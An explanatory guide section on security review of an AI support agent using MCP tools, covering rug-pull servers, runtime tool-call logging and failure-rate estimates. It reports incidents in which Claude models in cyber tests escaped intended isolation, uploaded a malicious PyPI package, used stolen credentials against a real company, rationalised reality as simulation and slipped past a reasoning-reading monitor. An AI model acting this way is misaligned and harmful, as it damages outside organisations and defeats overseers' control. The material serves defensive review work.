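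An engineer should export this information without secret values and date each item, because last year's permission list doesn't show what a token can do today. If the shop can't obtain an item, the reviewer should leave the question open instead of assuming a safe answer.

### Changes after the review

A review describes a system at one moment, but users can later connect an agent to new tools without involving an engineer. Errico and colleagues note that conventional code review depends on having a fixed program to inspect before release. With MCP, a support manager might add a server for sending customer surveys a week after the security review. The assistant would then have a new way to send data out, even though nobody had changed the reviewed code.

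In a "rug pull", the owner of an existing server, or someone who has compromised it, adds malicious behaviour after people have come to trust it. Errico and colleagues also describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a copy of every outgoing email. If the shop's email server began doing this after an update, customers would still receive their replies and might notice nothing wrong.

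A registry listing provides little protection. To list a server in the official MCP registry, a developer has to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain, but the code doesn't have to pass a security review or malware scan.

Shen and colleagues found that rug pulls fall under several agentic categories but match none of them precisely. A prompt with one question per category could therefore include a check of each supplier but no instruction to repeat it. The shop should keep a record of the tools, permissions, versions and descriptions that the reviewer approved. Software could compare this record with the running system each time the assistant starts, and block anything new until someone has reviewed it.

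For a server that runs on the shop's own computers, the record can include a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the server's code that changes if the code changes. A hash works less well for a server run by another company, which could change the code while keeping the same tool description. The shop would also need regular tests, such as sending an email through the server to a test mailbox and checking the mail service's delivery record for extra recipients.

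### Behaviour that appears only at runtime

Even if nothing changes, an agent still chooses its tool calls as it runs. Errico and colleagues point out that users want an agent to try another approach when it gets an error. This flexibility helps the assistant find a lost parcel, but could also lead it to work around a restriction.

The evidence for this gap should come from logs of repeated runs that show every tool call, its arguments and its result. The final answer isn't enough, since the assistant might send Ms Khan a perfect reply after searching other customers' records. Some runs should also start with memories of earlier conversations.

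A small number of successful runs is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer runs the same type of email 50 times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

At 200 similar emails a day, that rate would mean about 12 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't establish that. The shop should therefore use a fixed check in ordinary software, as well as tests, to prevent serious failures such as sending out another customer's order history.

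### False assumptions about the environment

The description of the environment can be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret text on a fictional target. They were told in all four prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

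In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

A reviewer who read only the prompts would have concluded that the models were offline. A better check would have been to try to reach an outside server controlled by the testers from inside the test environment. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

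A failed connection attempt doesn't prove that a test environment's isolation will hold. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently disclosed a case in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Testers should also monitor outgoing connections during the run and have a way to stop the run.

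Another false assumption was about permission to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A reviewer needs to see a written list of permitted targets, and also network rules that block everything else.

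A model's explanation is not reliable evidence about its environment. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In reruns, Mythos 5 continued the attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

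Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask for records of connections and actions as well as the model's reasoning.

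The search for incidents also depended on an assumption. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access, but this missed another group that had access, which included the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

These tests were unusual because the models were told to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It is assessing its own models, but has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

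The shop could make a similar mistake with a much simpler agent. If an engineer copies the support assistant for testing but leaves in the real mailbox token, the copy could respond to a made-up complaint by sending a real email to Ms Khan. Before running any tests, the engineer should confirm that the copy uses a separate mailbox, invented customers and the payment service's test key. They should then send a message from the copy to a test address and check which mailbox it came from.
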